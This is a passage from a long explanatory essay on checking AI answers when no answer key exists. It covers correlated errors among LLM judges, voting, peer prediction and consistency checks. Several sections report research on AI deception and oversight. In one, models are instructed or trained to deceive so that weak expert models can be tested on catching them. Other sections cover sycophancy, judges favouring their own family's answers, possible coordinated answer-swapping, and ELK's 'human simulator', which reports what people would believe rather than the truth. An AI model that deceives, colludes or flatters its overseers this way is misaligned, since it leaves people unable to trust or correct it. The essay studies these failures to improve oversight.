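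*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares repeated samples from one model with panels of different models whose members are equally accurate. The repeated samples can be less accurate as a panel but better calibrated, meaning that the share of samples behind an answer is a better guide to whether it is right. A user with some labelled questions could therefore learn how much to trust a vote such as nine out of ten. Without labels, a user can't tell whether a strong majority supports a right answer or an error that the model makes nearly every time.

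### How often different models fail together

Different models might do better, since different companies train them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on exam questions with known answers, measuring how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On 14,042 questions with four options, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for shared companies and architectures.

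Random choice is a low baseline, because exam writers pick wrong options that will tempt people. Students who get such a question wrong probably tend to choose the same option too. Shared wrong answers harm a vote equally, whatever their cause. Open-ended questions should protect a vote better, since two models are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong twelve-digit number by accident, though they can still do so by making the same mistake.

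Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if they answered independently. On questions with ten options, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 0.1%. If two models with that accuracy agreed on 90% of the questions, CAPA would be (0.90 − 0.811) ÷ (1 − 0.811), or about 0.47. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy. It was only slightly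 higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Shared errors lead to false passes when one model grades another. Qwen2.5-72B, judging without an answer key, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that has the wrong answer to a question will mark the right answer wrong. This opposite error matters more for superhuman systems.

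Newer models share at least as many of their errors as older ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models. (A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means that they always fail together.) Three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.42, so using models from three companies instead of one didn't make the errors less correlated.

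These figures can go into Goldman's ratio. If two judges have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong = e + ρ × (1 − e)

With e at 8% and ρ at 0.56, the second judge agrees with the first about 96% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the first is right by only about 1.6, compared with 11.5 if their errors were independent. The small open-weight judges were right only about 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. By the same arithmetic, agreement from one of them would multiply the odds by about 1.5, nearly as much as agreement from the far more accurate second judge.

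For a whole panel, researchers often convert the average correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so by the formula the nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

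Kohli's counts also show how reliable unanimous verdicts were. The panel's majority was right on 720 items and wrong on 280. All nine models agreed on 290 of the right verdicts (40%) and 29 of the wrong ones (10%), a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Unanimous verdicts were therefore wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent.

Majority votes do poorly when models make the same mistakes, and may do worse than the best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but identifying which one requires the answers, and identifying the best single model also requires labeled questions.

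A judge with a different design might fail on different questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on grading tasks with human labels. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. The test used each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales. The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's errors and 86.5% of the Decider's. If the errors were independent, the rates would have been about 50% and 48%, judging by how often the language models gave the same wrong grades elsewhere. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% and 79.8%.

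Correlation is harder to interpret for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that had already resolved. The errors, measured as the probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. Because the models might have seen some outcomes in training, Spiro also removed the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty, and the correlation was 0.78. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd and concludes that the three models are practically one forecaster.

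The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the same outcome. Two programs that answered 0.4 and 0.6 to every question without reading it would have perfectly correlated errors, and even ideal forecasters would be surprised by the same unlikely events. The correlation therefore doesn't show how much of the shared error is due to mistakes rather than bad luck. With errors this correlated, averaging the three models would lower their Brier score by only about 15%, whereas independent errors with no overall bias would allow a reduction of two thirds.

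### Shared mistakes and wrong labels

A similar doubt affects the other studies, because good models will also appear to fail together when they are right and the label is wrong. Suppose two judges are each wrong 3% of the time, independently, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Measured against those labels, each judge seems to be right about 92% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.59. That is close to what Hossain and colleagues found for the three leading models, although it doesn't follow that 5% of RewardBench's labels are wrong. To test the effect of bad labels, they flipped up to 10% of them at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But they used the small open-weight judges, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few more apparent errors made little difference.

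Wrong labels could also explain part of why similarity among models rises with capability, because they make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. Rao and Callison-Burch note that, in the datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors.

Wrong labels probably don't fully explain the models' lack of independence. When Kohli considered only the 179 items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent ones. He also estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same tasks. This comparison favors people because the answer most of them gave was defined as correct, so any mistake most of them shared wasn't counted.

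When nobody can answer a question, how much to trust agreement among models depends on why good models agree on answers that differ from a test's answer key. If the main reason is that the key is wrong, their agreement deserves more trust than these studies suggest. If the models share real mistakes, it deserves as little trust as the studies suggest, and perhaps less on questions further from anything in the tests.

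### What disagreement proves

Disagreement between two judges puts an upper limit on the accuracy of at least one of them, without requiring labels or an assumption that their errors are independent. Suppose they differ on 60 of 100 yes/no questions. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of the 60, so together they made at least 60 errors. At least one of them therefore made 30 or more errors and is at most 70% accurate. If they agree on all 100 questions, their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

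Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses agreement and disagreement among judges to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum standard, such as being right more than half the time on each type of question. The program then considers every possible number of questions of each type in the answer key. If none of these possibilities would let all the judges meet the standard, given their answers, at least one judge falls short. The alarm doesn't identify which one, but in principle it never gives a false alarm.

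Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge decides whether chatbot response A or B is better, or calls a tie. The judges were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators. He reports that no answer key could make both judges right more than half the time on each verdict, which triggers the alarm. His published counts don't support this, as the answer key in the last column shows.

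| First judge | Second judge | Comparisons | A possible key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
| A | B | 2 | A |
| tie | A | 1 | A |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| tie | B | 6 | B |
| tie | tie | 3 | tie |

Under this key, the first judge is right on 5 of the 6 As, 10 of the 16 Bs and all 3 ties. The second is right on 4 of the 6 As, all 16 Bs and all 3 ties. Both meet the standard, so the alarm should not go off.

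The simpler count of disagreements still shows that at least one judge is at most 80% accurate, because the judges differ on 9 of the 25 comparisons and so one of them must have made at least five errors. Judged against the votes of human experts, the two were right on only 14 and 15 comparisons. They made 21 errors between them, and their disagreements prove only 9. Correlated errors are a problem here as well, since the alarm can't detect errors that the judges share.

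Corrada-Emmanuel adds that a tester can treat a doubtful answer key as one more judge. If the models and the key can't all meet the standard together, either a model or the key is at fault. This check is useful when the labels are in dispute, though it can't identify which is at fault.

The same caution applies when a superhuman system disagrees with weaker judges. The disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong, and it may well be the judges. Rejecting every answer they dispute would discard many of the answers people wanted the system for.

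### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians can get more than a bound from unlabelled verdicts if they assume that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. This means that among questions with the same true answer, one judge's error makes another's no more or less likely. With one yes/no judge, a tester observes one number, the share of yes verdicts, but has three unknowns: the true share of yes answers, the judge's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes, and its accuracy on those whose answer is no. With three judges there are seven unknowns, but there are also eight possible patterns of verdicts (yes-yes-yes, yes-yes-no and so on). Since the frequencies of the eight patterns add up to 100%, the tester observes seven independent numbers, which is enough to solve for all seven unknowns if the assumption holds.

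*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) traces this kind of estimate to Dawid and Skene (1979), who used it on doctors reviewing medical charts. The procedure starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdicts. It estimates each judge's accuracy from these answers, uses the accuracies to improve the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two diagnostic tests are enough if both are used on two populations with different rates of disease and each test is equally accurate in both populations. This setup has six unknowns and six observed numbers.

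A simplified version shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. If each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and two judges have accuracies a₁ and a₂, then:

agreement rate = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

If three judges make independent errors on yes/no questions, their pairwise agreement rates give three equations for their three accuracies. If every pair agrees 68% of the time, each judge could be 80% accurate, since two such judges would both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time. An accuracy of 20% fits equally well, because judges who are usually wrong also agree. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out that this ambiguity remains even in the exact solution, so someone has to choose between the two, usually by assuming that the judges are better than chance.

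When the independence assumption fails, the method overestimates accuracy. Suppose the judges are still 80% accurate, but when one is wrong, each of the others is wrong half the time. Every pair then agrees 80% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 89%. If the judges share every error, they always agree, and the formula gives 100% whether their true accuracy is 80% or 60%. The overestimate is therefore largest when judges are inaccurate and make the same mistakes, which is when a tester most needs a warning. On Kohli's main dataset, the method of Dawid and Skene recovered the right answers slightly less often than a plain majority vote, 70.7% against 72.0%.

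In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) estimated the accuracy of AI judges from their pattern of agreement, then compared the estimates with official scores in a contest for debating programs. Six models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, judged thousands of debate responses on four criteria. One criterion, "quality", required a response to be true and supported by evidence. The agreement analysis also included simple measures such as length. On quality, the estimates averaged 0.687, while the judges' official F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged 0.244.

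Accuracy and F1 are different scales, so the gap between these two numbers means little by itself. The judges' precision is more informative. The organisers' baseline, which evidently approved every response, had a precision of 0.24 on quality, so about 24% of the responses were good. The six models had a precision of between 0.15 and 0.18, so a response they approved was less likely to be good than one picked at random. The likelihood ratio of their approval was about 0.6 to 0.7.

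The same six models had also written most of the responses. The official annotators found that between 2% and 31% of each model's responses met the quality criterion, compared with 100% for the organisers' own debating program. The models nevertheless scored their own and one another's responses higher than that program's. In one debate, GPT-4.1 was supposed to oppose a user who argued that the Earth is round, but it argued the same side. The annotators failed its response on all four criteria, while all six models passed it on all four. Miyaguchi and Johnston think the quality criterion was too broad, so part of the gap between the annotators and the models may come from different ideas of what "quality" means. Whatever the cause, the gap could not be detected from the models' agreement with one another.

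Hossain and colleagues also tried a version of the estimate that allows for links between related judges, such as models from the same company. Its ranking of the judges was only slightly closer to the ranking by official scores, with the rank correlation on quality rising from 0.22 to 0.29. A tester has to know how large shared errors are to correct for them properly, and Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring them on a small set of trusted examples.

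## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps predict the other respondents' answers, so a minority answer can score highest. A vote selects the most common answer, even when it is a mistake that most respondents share.

The simplest version is a rule from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017). Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the respondents predicted.

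The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is far better known, so most people say yes. Suppose that 65% say yes and 35% say no (these figures are invented). The yes voters predict that 85% of people will say yes. The no voters know that the mistake is common and predict 70%. The average prediction is then about 80% (0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 70%). The correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular because it gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 20%.

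Prelec and colleagues explain why this works by imagining two possible worlds. In the world where Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% of people say yes, and in the world where it is, 90% do. Respondents know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. An actual share below their predictions means Philadelphia isn't the capital, and one above them means it is. The majority vote can't distinguish the two worlds because most people say yes in both. Prelec and colleagues also show that weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve this problem, by constructing two questions with identical votes and identical confidence but opposite right answers.

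In tests on people, using 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. The art questions show how a majority vote can waste information. An art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but the majority of a panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

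The rule has helped much less with language models. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five open-weight models, both with 25 answers from one model and with 125 answers pooled from all five. The rule did not consistently improve on a single answer. On 100 true/false questions from the BoolQ benchmark, its accuracy was within about two percentage points of a majority vote for every model. The rule needs a minority of respondents who know the answer and expect the others to get it wrong, and the researchers rarely found such a minority.

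They also report that on 35 very hard yes/no questions, choosing the surprisingly *unpopular* answer was right 80% of the time. But the models were right on only 10% to 28% of these questions, so reversing any one model's answers would have done about as well.

### From a voting rule to a score

Peer prediction began as a way of paying people for honest answers that nobody could check, such as feedback on an online seller. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed turning each person's report into a prediction of another person's report, and paying for the accuracy of that prediction. The organiser had to know in advance how the reports were related. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) removed this requirement by asking the respondents for predictions. It pays each answer an information score:

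information score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

Respondents earn a separate score for accurate predictions. With the invented Philadelphia figures and Prelec's geometric average, "no" scores about 0.60 and "yes" about −0.20. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that the original proof that honesty is rewarded requires a very large number of respondents.

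Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. The models being scored, called participants, only answer the question. Another model, called the expert, makes the predictions. The procedure is:

1. The participants answer the question independently.
2. The program picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
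3. The expert estimates the probability of the target's exact answer without seeing the source's answer.
4. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
5. The source receives log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).
6. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and averages each participant's scores as a source.

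The expert can be much weaker than the participants. It needs examples of how their answers tend to be related, so it receives three earlier questions with both participants' answers.

To see how the score works, suppose the two Philadelphia worlds are equally likely at the start and the expert knows the voting percentages but no geography. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives a 75% chance that the target says yes. It raises this estimate to 78% if the source says yes and lowers it to 66% if the source says no. The table shows the resulting scores, using natural logarithms.

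| Source's answer | Score if target says yes | Score if target says no | Average if 60% say yes | Average if 90% say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ln(0.78/0.75) = 0.04 | ln(0.22/0.25) = −0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| No | ln(0.66/0.75) = −0.13 | ln(0.34/0.25) = 0.31 | 0.05 | −0.08 |

When Philadelphia isn't the capital, "no" has the higher average score even though only 40% of participants give it, and when Philadelphia is the capital, "yes" has the higher average score. Matching another participant on a rare answer scores 0.31, compared with 0.04 for a common one, because the expert already expected the common answer.

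### What the theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. When everyone is honest, a source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much knowing one answer helps predict the other. A source can't increase this mutual information by altering its answer without learning anything new. In the Philadelphia example, a participant who privately believes "no" expects to score about 0.02 for answering "no" and −0.02 for answering "yes".

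"Honest" here means that participants report what they believe, so the theorem does not rule out sincere mistakes. The theorem also applies only to participants that try to maximise the score, either because they were trained to or because they reason about it, and ordinary models do neither. Even people may not respond as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites an online study in which participants told the truth more often when paid a fixed amount than when paid by peer prediction.

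Other strategies can tie with honesty for the highest payoff. If every participant swaps yes and no, and the expert learns this, all the scores stay the same. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no scheme in a large class can guarantee honest answers a strictly higher payoff than such a swap. They consider swaps unnatural because people would need extreme coordination. Copies of one model might need less coordination, since whatever leads one copy to swap its answers could lead the others to do the same.

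The theorem also assumes a common prior, which means that all participants and experts agree on how likely every combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues call this the biggest barrier to practical use. Their second theorem replaces it with many participants and experts whose beliefs are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least:

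(16V ÷ ε) × ln(V ÷ ε + K ÷ δ)

V measures how much beliefs can vary, ε is the most that anyone can gain by lying, K is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If a question has four options and nobody gives any of them less than a 1% chance, V is at most about 9. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula then gives about 7,500 participants and as many experts. Even with that many, the possible gain of 0.1 from lying is more than a participant loses by lying in the Philadelphia example. These numbers are sufficient, and far fewer people may be enough in practice, but the theorem guarantees little for the small groups that Qiu and colleagues tested, which often had four participants and one expert.

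*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) avoids the common prior in another way. It assumes that agents with different private information also have different beliefs about the other agents, and that the designer knows which beliefs go with which information. If every lie lowers an agent's expected score by at least d, and the agent can otherwise gain at most M from lying, then multiplying all scores by M/d removes the incentive to lie. Large payments to people are expensive, but a training reward can be multiplied without spending more money. The difficulty is that the designer has to know the agents' beliefs in advance.

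The method assumes that each participant's private information is related to what the others know, which is perhaps its most awkward assumption for superhuman systems. In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a participant has no incentive to report something that only it knows, because the report wouldn't help anyone predict the other answers. If only one model makes a discovery, it may therefore get no credit for it.

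### Experiments with weak experts

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. To see whether the method could repair a deceptive model, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B served as participants, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters. Qiu and colleagues then used 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to train the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on quality ratings from an ordinary judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

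The result shows that a very weak expert can help restore knowledge a model already had, but not that peer prediction can teach a model anything new. Three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model, so most of the high-scoring answers presumably came from them. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that hadn't learned to deceive.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train a 3-billion-parameter model not to change its answers to suit the user. For each true/false question, the model gave 64 answers, each with a prediction of how people would answer, and the resulting score served as the training reward. The training did not use the correct answers to the questions. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23%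 to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the score tracks the model's own beliefs, so it helps most when the model knows the answer but doesn't give it.

For evaluation without training, Qiu and colleagues used Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants, and the larger models tended to score higher. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

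To test whether the scores could detect deception, Qiu and colleagues instructed copies of the same model either to answer honestly or to deceive convincingly. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Surprisingly, peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as the gap widened. The researchers suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one depends on the source. An honest source therefore helps a weak expert more, and a deceptive source misleads it more.

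The trend has exceptions. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter participants from the same family, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and the same participants, it scored higher on only 44%, which is worse than chance. The highest figure, 81%, came from an expert almost five times larger than the participants.

Telling honest answers from deceptive ones is also different from telling right answers from wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores tell right from wrong, using four participant models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct.

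| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Ordinary judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes/no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative correlations. With the largest expert, higher-scoring answers were less likely to be right. A user therefore has to choose the expert carefully, and Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. The scores only rank participants against one another, so a user who wants to pass or fail answers also needs labels to choose a cutoff.

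### Falsehoods that participants share

The main objection to peer prediction is that a shared falsehood can help predict other answers just as well as a shared truth. Suppose participants in the Philadelphia example base their answers on an influential website rather than on geography. If 90% say yes when the website says Philadelphia is the capital, and 60% say yes when it says it isn't, every number in the table of scores stays the same, but the highest-scoring answer is now whatever the website says. A similar problem arises if participants all rely on some easy feature of a question instead of working out the answer. *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* warns that peer prediction allows equilibria in which nobody evaluates carefully.

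If the participants are certain to give the same answer, the expert can predict it without help and every score is zero. A vote would then accept a unanimous mistake, while peer prediction would neither accept nor detect it. Unanimous mistakes can be common on hard questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed on 29% of the questions in a very difficult medical benchmark, and 79% of those answers were wrong.

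Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive participants. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert of 0.36 billion parameters, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

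They answer the objection by using a large and diverse group. A lie designed to fit one participant's beliefs will then fail to predict the others' answers, and a participant can seldom be sure that nobody else knows what it knows. They found some support for this, since the scores separated honest from deceptive answers better with more participants. The method also worked when the participants came from different model families, so it doesn't depend only on honest copies of one model resembling each other.

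Diversity is hard to get, though, because different companies' models share many of their errors. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their main panel of ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Adding similar models would increase the number of participants in the second theorem's formula without supplying the independent beliefs that the theorem assumes. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues describe diversity as more of a heuristic than a robust solution to collusion and to knowledge that only one participant has. They also suggest including people as participants. People would probably make different mistakes from the models, but if no person can answer a question, people's answers to it may contain little information that a correct answer could help predict.

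## Errors that stay internally consistent

When every participant in peer prediction relies on the same false website, the false answer earns the best scores. A single model can do something similar if it has one false belief and answers every related question to match. This is a consistent error, a systematic mistake that violates none of the relations a tester checks. The argument that more checks of the same kind can't rule out such errors has four steps:

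1. A check that doesn't use the right answers tests a relation between answers. For instance, two probabilities must add up to 1, or two models must agree.
2. Some changes turn right answers into wrong ones but preserve that relation.
3. If a change preserves every relation the tester checks, the changed answers pass whenever the right answers would.
4. The results are then the same in both cases, so they can't show which answers the system gave.

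The checks can't help a tester tell the right answers from the changed ones, because their results are equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1). Asking more questions doesn't help, because the change preserves the relation on those questions too.

The simplest change is to swap true and false. Suppose a model labels statements with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a tester checks that the labels of each statement and its negation add up to 1. Swapping turns every label v into 1 − v, so the new total is:

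(1 − v(A)) + (1 − v(not A)) = 2 − (v(A) + v(not A)) = 2 − 1 = 1

A model that is wrong about every statement therefore passes just as well as one that is right about every statement.

Adding a second relation can expose the swap. If A is true and B is false, "A and B" is false. After the swap, A is false but "A and B" is true, which is a contradiction. But other errors are still consistent. Twenty unrelated facts allow 2²⁰, or about a million, logically consistent combinations of true and false, and only one of them is right.

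The four chess rules that Fluri and colleagues used have a similar gap. If all of a perfect engine's evaluations were halved, it would score a completely won position as 0.5, but it would still pass all four rules because it would give equivalent positions equal scores and recommend the best move. The rule on recommended moves does catch an engine whose evaluations all have their signs reversed, because that engine recommends the worst move and its evaluation usually changes after it plays the move.

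This argument shows that consistent errors are possible, but they may still be rare. A model that gets one question wrong is unlikely to make matching mistakes on ten others, which is why consistency checks can catch errors. Consistent errors are a concern only if we have some reason to expect a system's mistakes to match.

### A model that reports what people would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes one such reason. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look normal, but the system may be able to predict what happened. To find out what the system predicts, people train a "reporter" to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", using cases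 where they are sure of the answer.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. ARC calls them the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator answers from the system's internal model of what happened. The human simulator predicts what a person who had seen the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when people would be wrong, and the training data either omits such cases or labels them incorrectly.

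The human simulator would also pass consistency checks. After the theft, it would answer that the diamond is in the vault, that nobody has taken it and that the stand isn't empty. These answers are all false, but they fit together because they describe a situation that a sensible person could believe. Simulating better-informed people would make it wrong less often, but it would still be wrong wherever the system had information they lacked.

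A model that simulates people and copies their lapses in reasoning would fail some consistency checks, but one that simulates careful people with incomplete evidence would not. Comparing models may not help either, because many learn from human writing and ratings, and models that simulate the same people would agree with each other.

ARC didn't show that training usually produces a simulator. Which reporter would be easier to learn is an open question, and the answer may differ between systems. But a tester who has only consistency checks and questions that people can answer has no way to find out.

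### Coherent stories and agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have raised a similar objection to the coherence theory of truth, which holds that a statement is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Bertrand Russell's example was the claim that Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder. The bishop died in his bed, but anyone could invent a trial, a motive and witnesses to fit the claim into a coherent story.

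The weaker idea that coherence is evidence of truth is harder to dismiss. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. We would have little reason to believe any one of them alone, but their agreement can make the story very probable. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. A person named by one witness has a 10% chance of being guilty. The chance rises to 55% if two witnesses independently name the same person, and to 93% if three do.

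The witnesses must be independent and do better than chance. Witnesses who merely copied the first would add nothing, like the guru's followers. If all three were guessing, the probability would stay at its initial 1%.

It would be useful to have a measure of coherence that always identified the more probable of two stories. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, proved that there is no such measure, even under favourable conditions. They assumed that independent and equally reliable witnesses each report one claim, and they compared only stories with the same prior probability of being entirely true. Under these conditions:

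chance that the whole story is true = a₀ ÷ (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the n claims are false, and x measures the witnesses' reliability. It is the probability that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that the witness reports it if it is true, so a smaller x means a more reliable witness. The table applies the formula to two invented stories with three claims each.

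| | All three true | One false | Two false | All three false | Chance true if x = 0.1 | Chance true if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First story | 10% | 20% | 0% | 70% | 83% | 35% |
| Second story | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 92% | 31% |

The second story is more probable if the witnesses are good, and the first is more probable if they are poor. A measure based only on how the claims fit together has to rank the stories the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

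Olsson (2005), in *Against Coherence*, reached a similar conclusion about two witnesses who independently make the same claim, each of whom is either fully reliable or guessing. If each witness has a 10% chance of being reliable, their agreement makes a claim with a 10% prior probability about 33% likely to be true, and one with a 50% prior about 60% likely. If each has a 50% chance of being reliable, the figures are 93% and 90%, so the claim with the lower prior becomes the more likely of the two.

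Agreement still raises the probability of a story when Lewis's conditions hold, so these results don't contradict him. But judging how probable a coherent story is requires knowing something about the reliability of its sources. A thousand consistent answers from one model are much weaker evidence than a thousand agreeing witnesses, because the answers all come from the same source.

### Thermometers without a standard

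Scientists have nevertheless improved instruments without a correct one to compare them with. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault did this with thermometers in the 1840s. Nobody knew whether mercury or air expanded evenly as it got hotter, because testing this required a thermometer already known to be right.

Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed. He made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass and found that they differed by several degrees at high temperatures, and he had no good reason to prefer one kind of glass. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different pressures, so he chose air.

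Regnault's test was a consistency check, and it had the same weakness as the others. If all air thermometers read 205 degrees when the true temperature was 200, they would still agree. Regnault could reject mercury as a precise standard, but he couldn't prove that air was right. Physicists later defined temperature through the theory of heat, which gave them a partly independent way to check air thermometers. The corrections turned out to be small.

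Regnault's check was informative partly because he deliberately varied possible sources of error, such as the glass. A tester can do the same with a language model by varying, for instance, whose opinion the prompt mentions. Regnault's check was also informative because his thermometers couldn't adjust themselves to agree, whereas a model can if its developers reward it for agreement.

### Looking for truth inside a model

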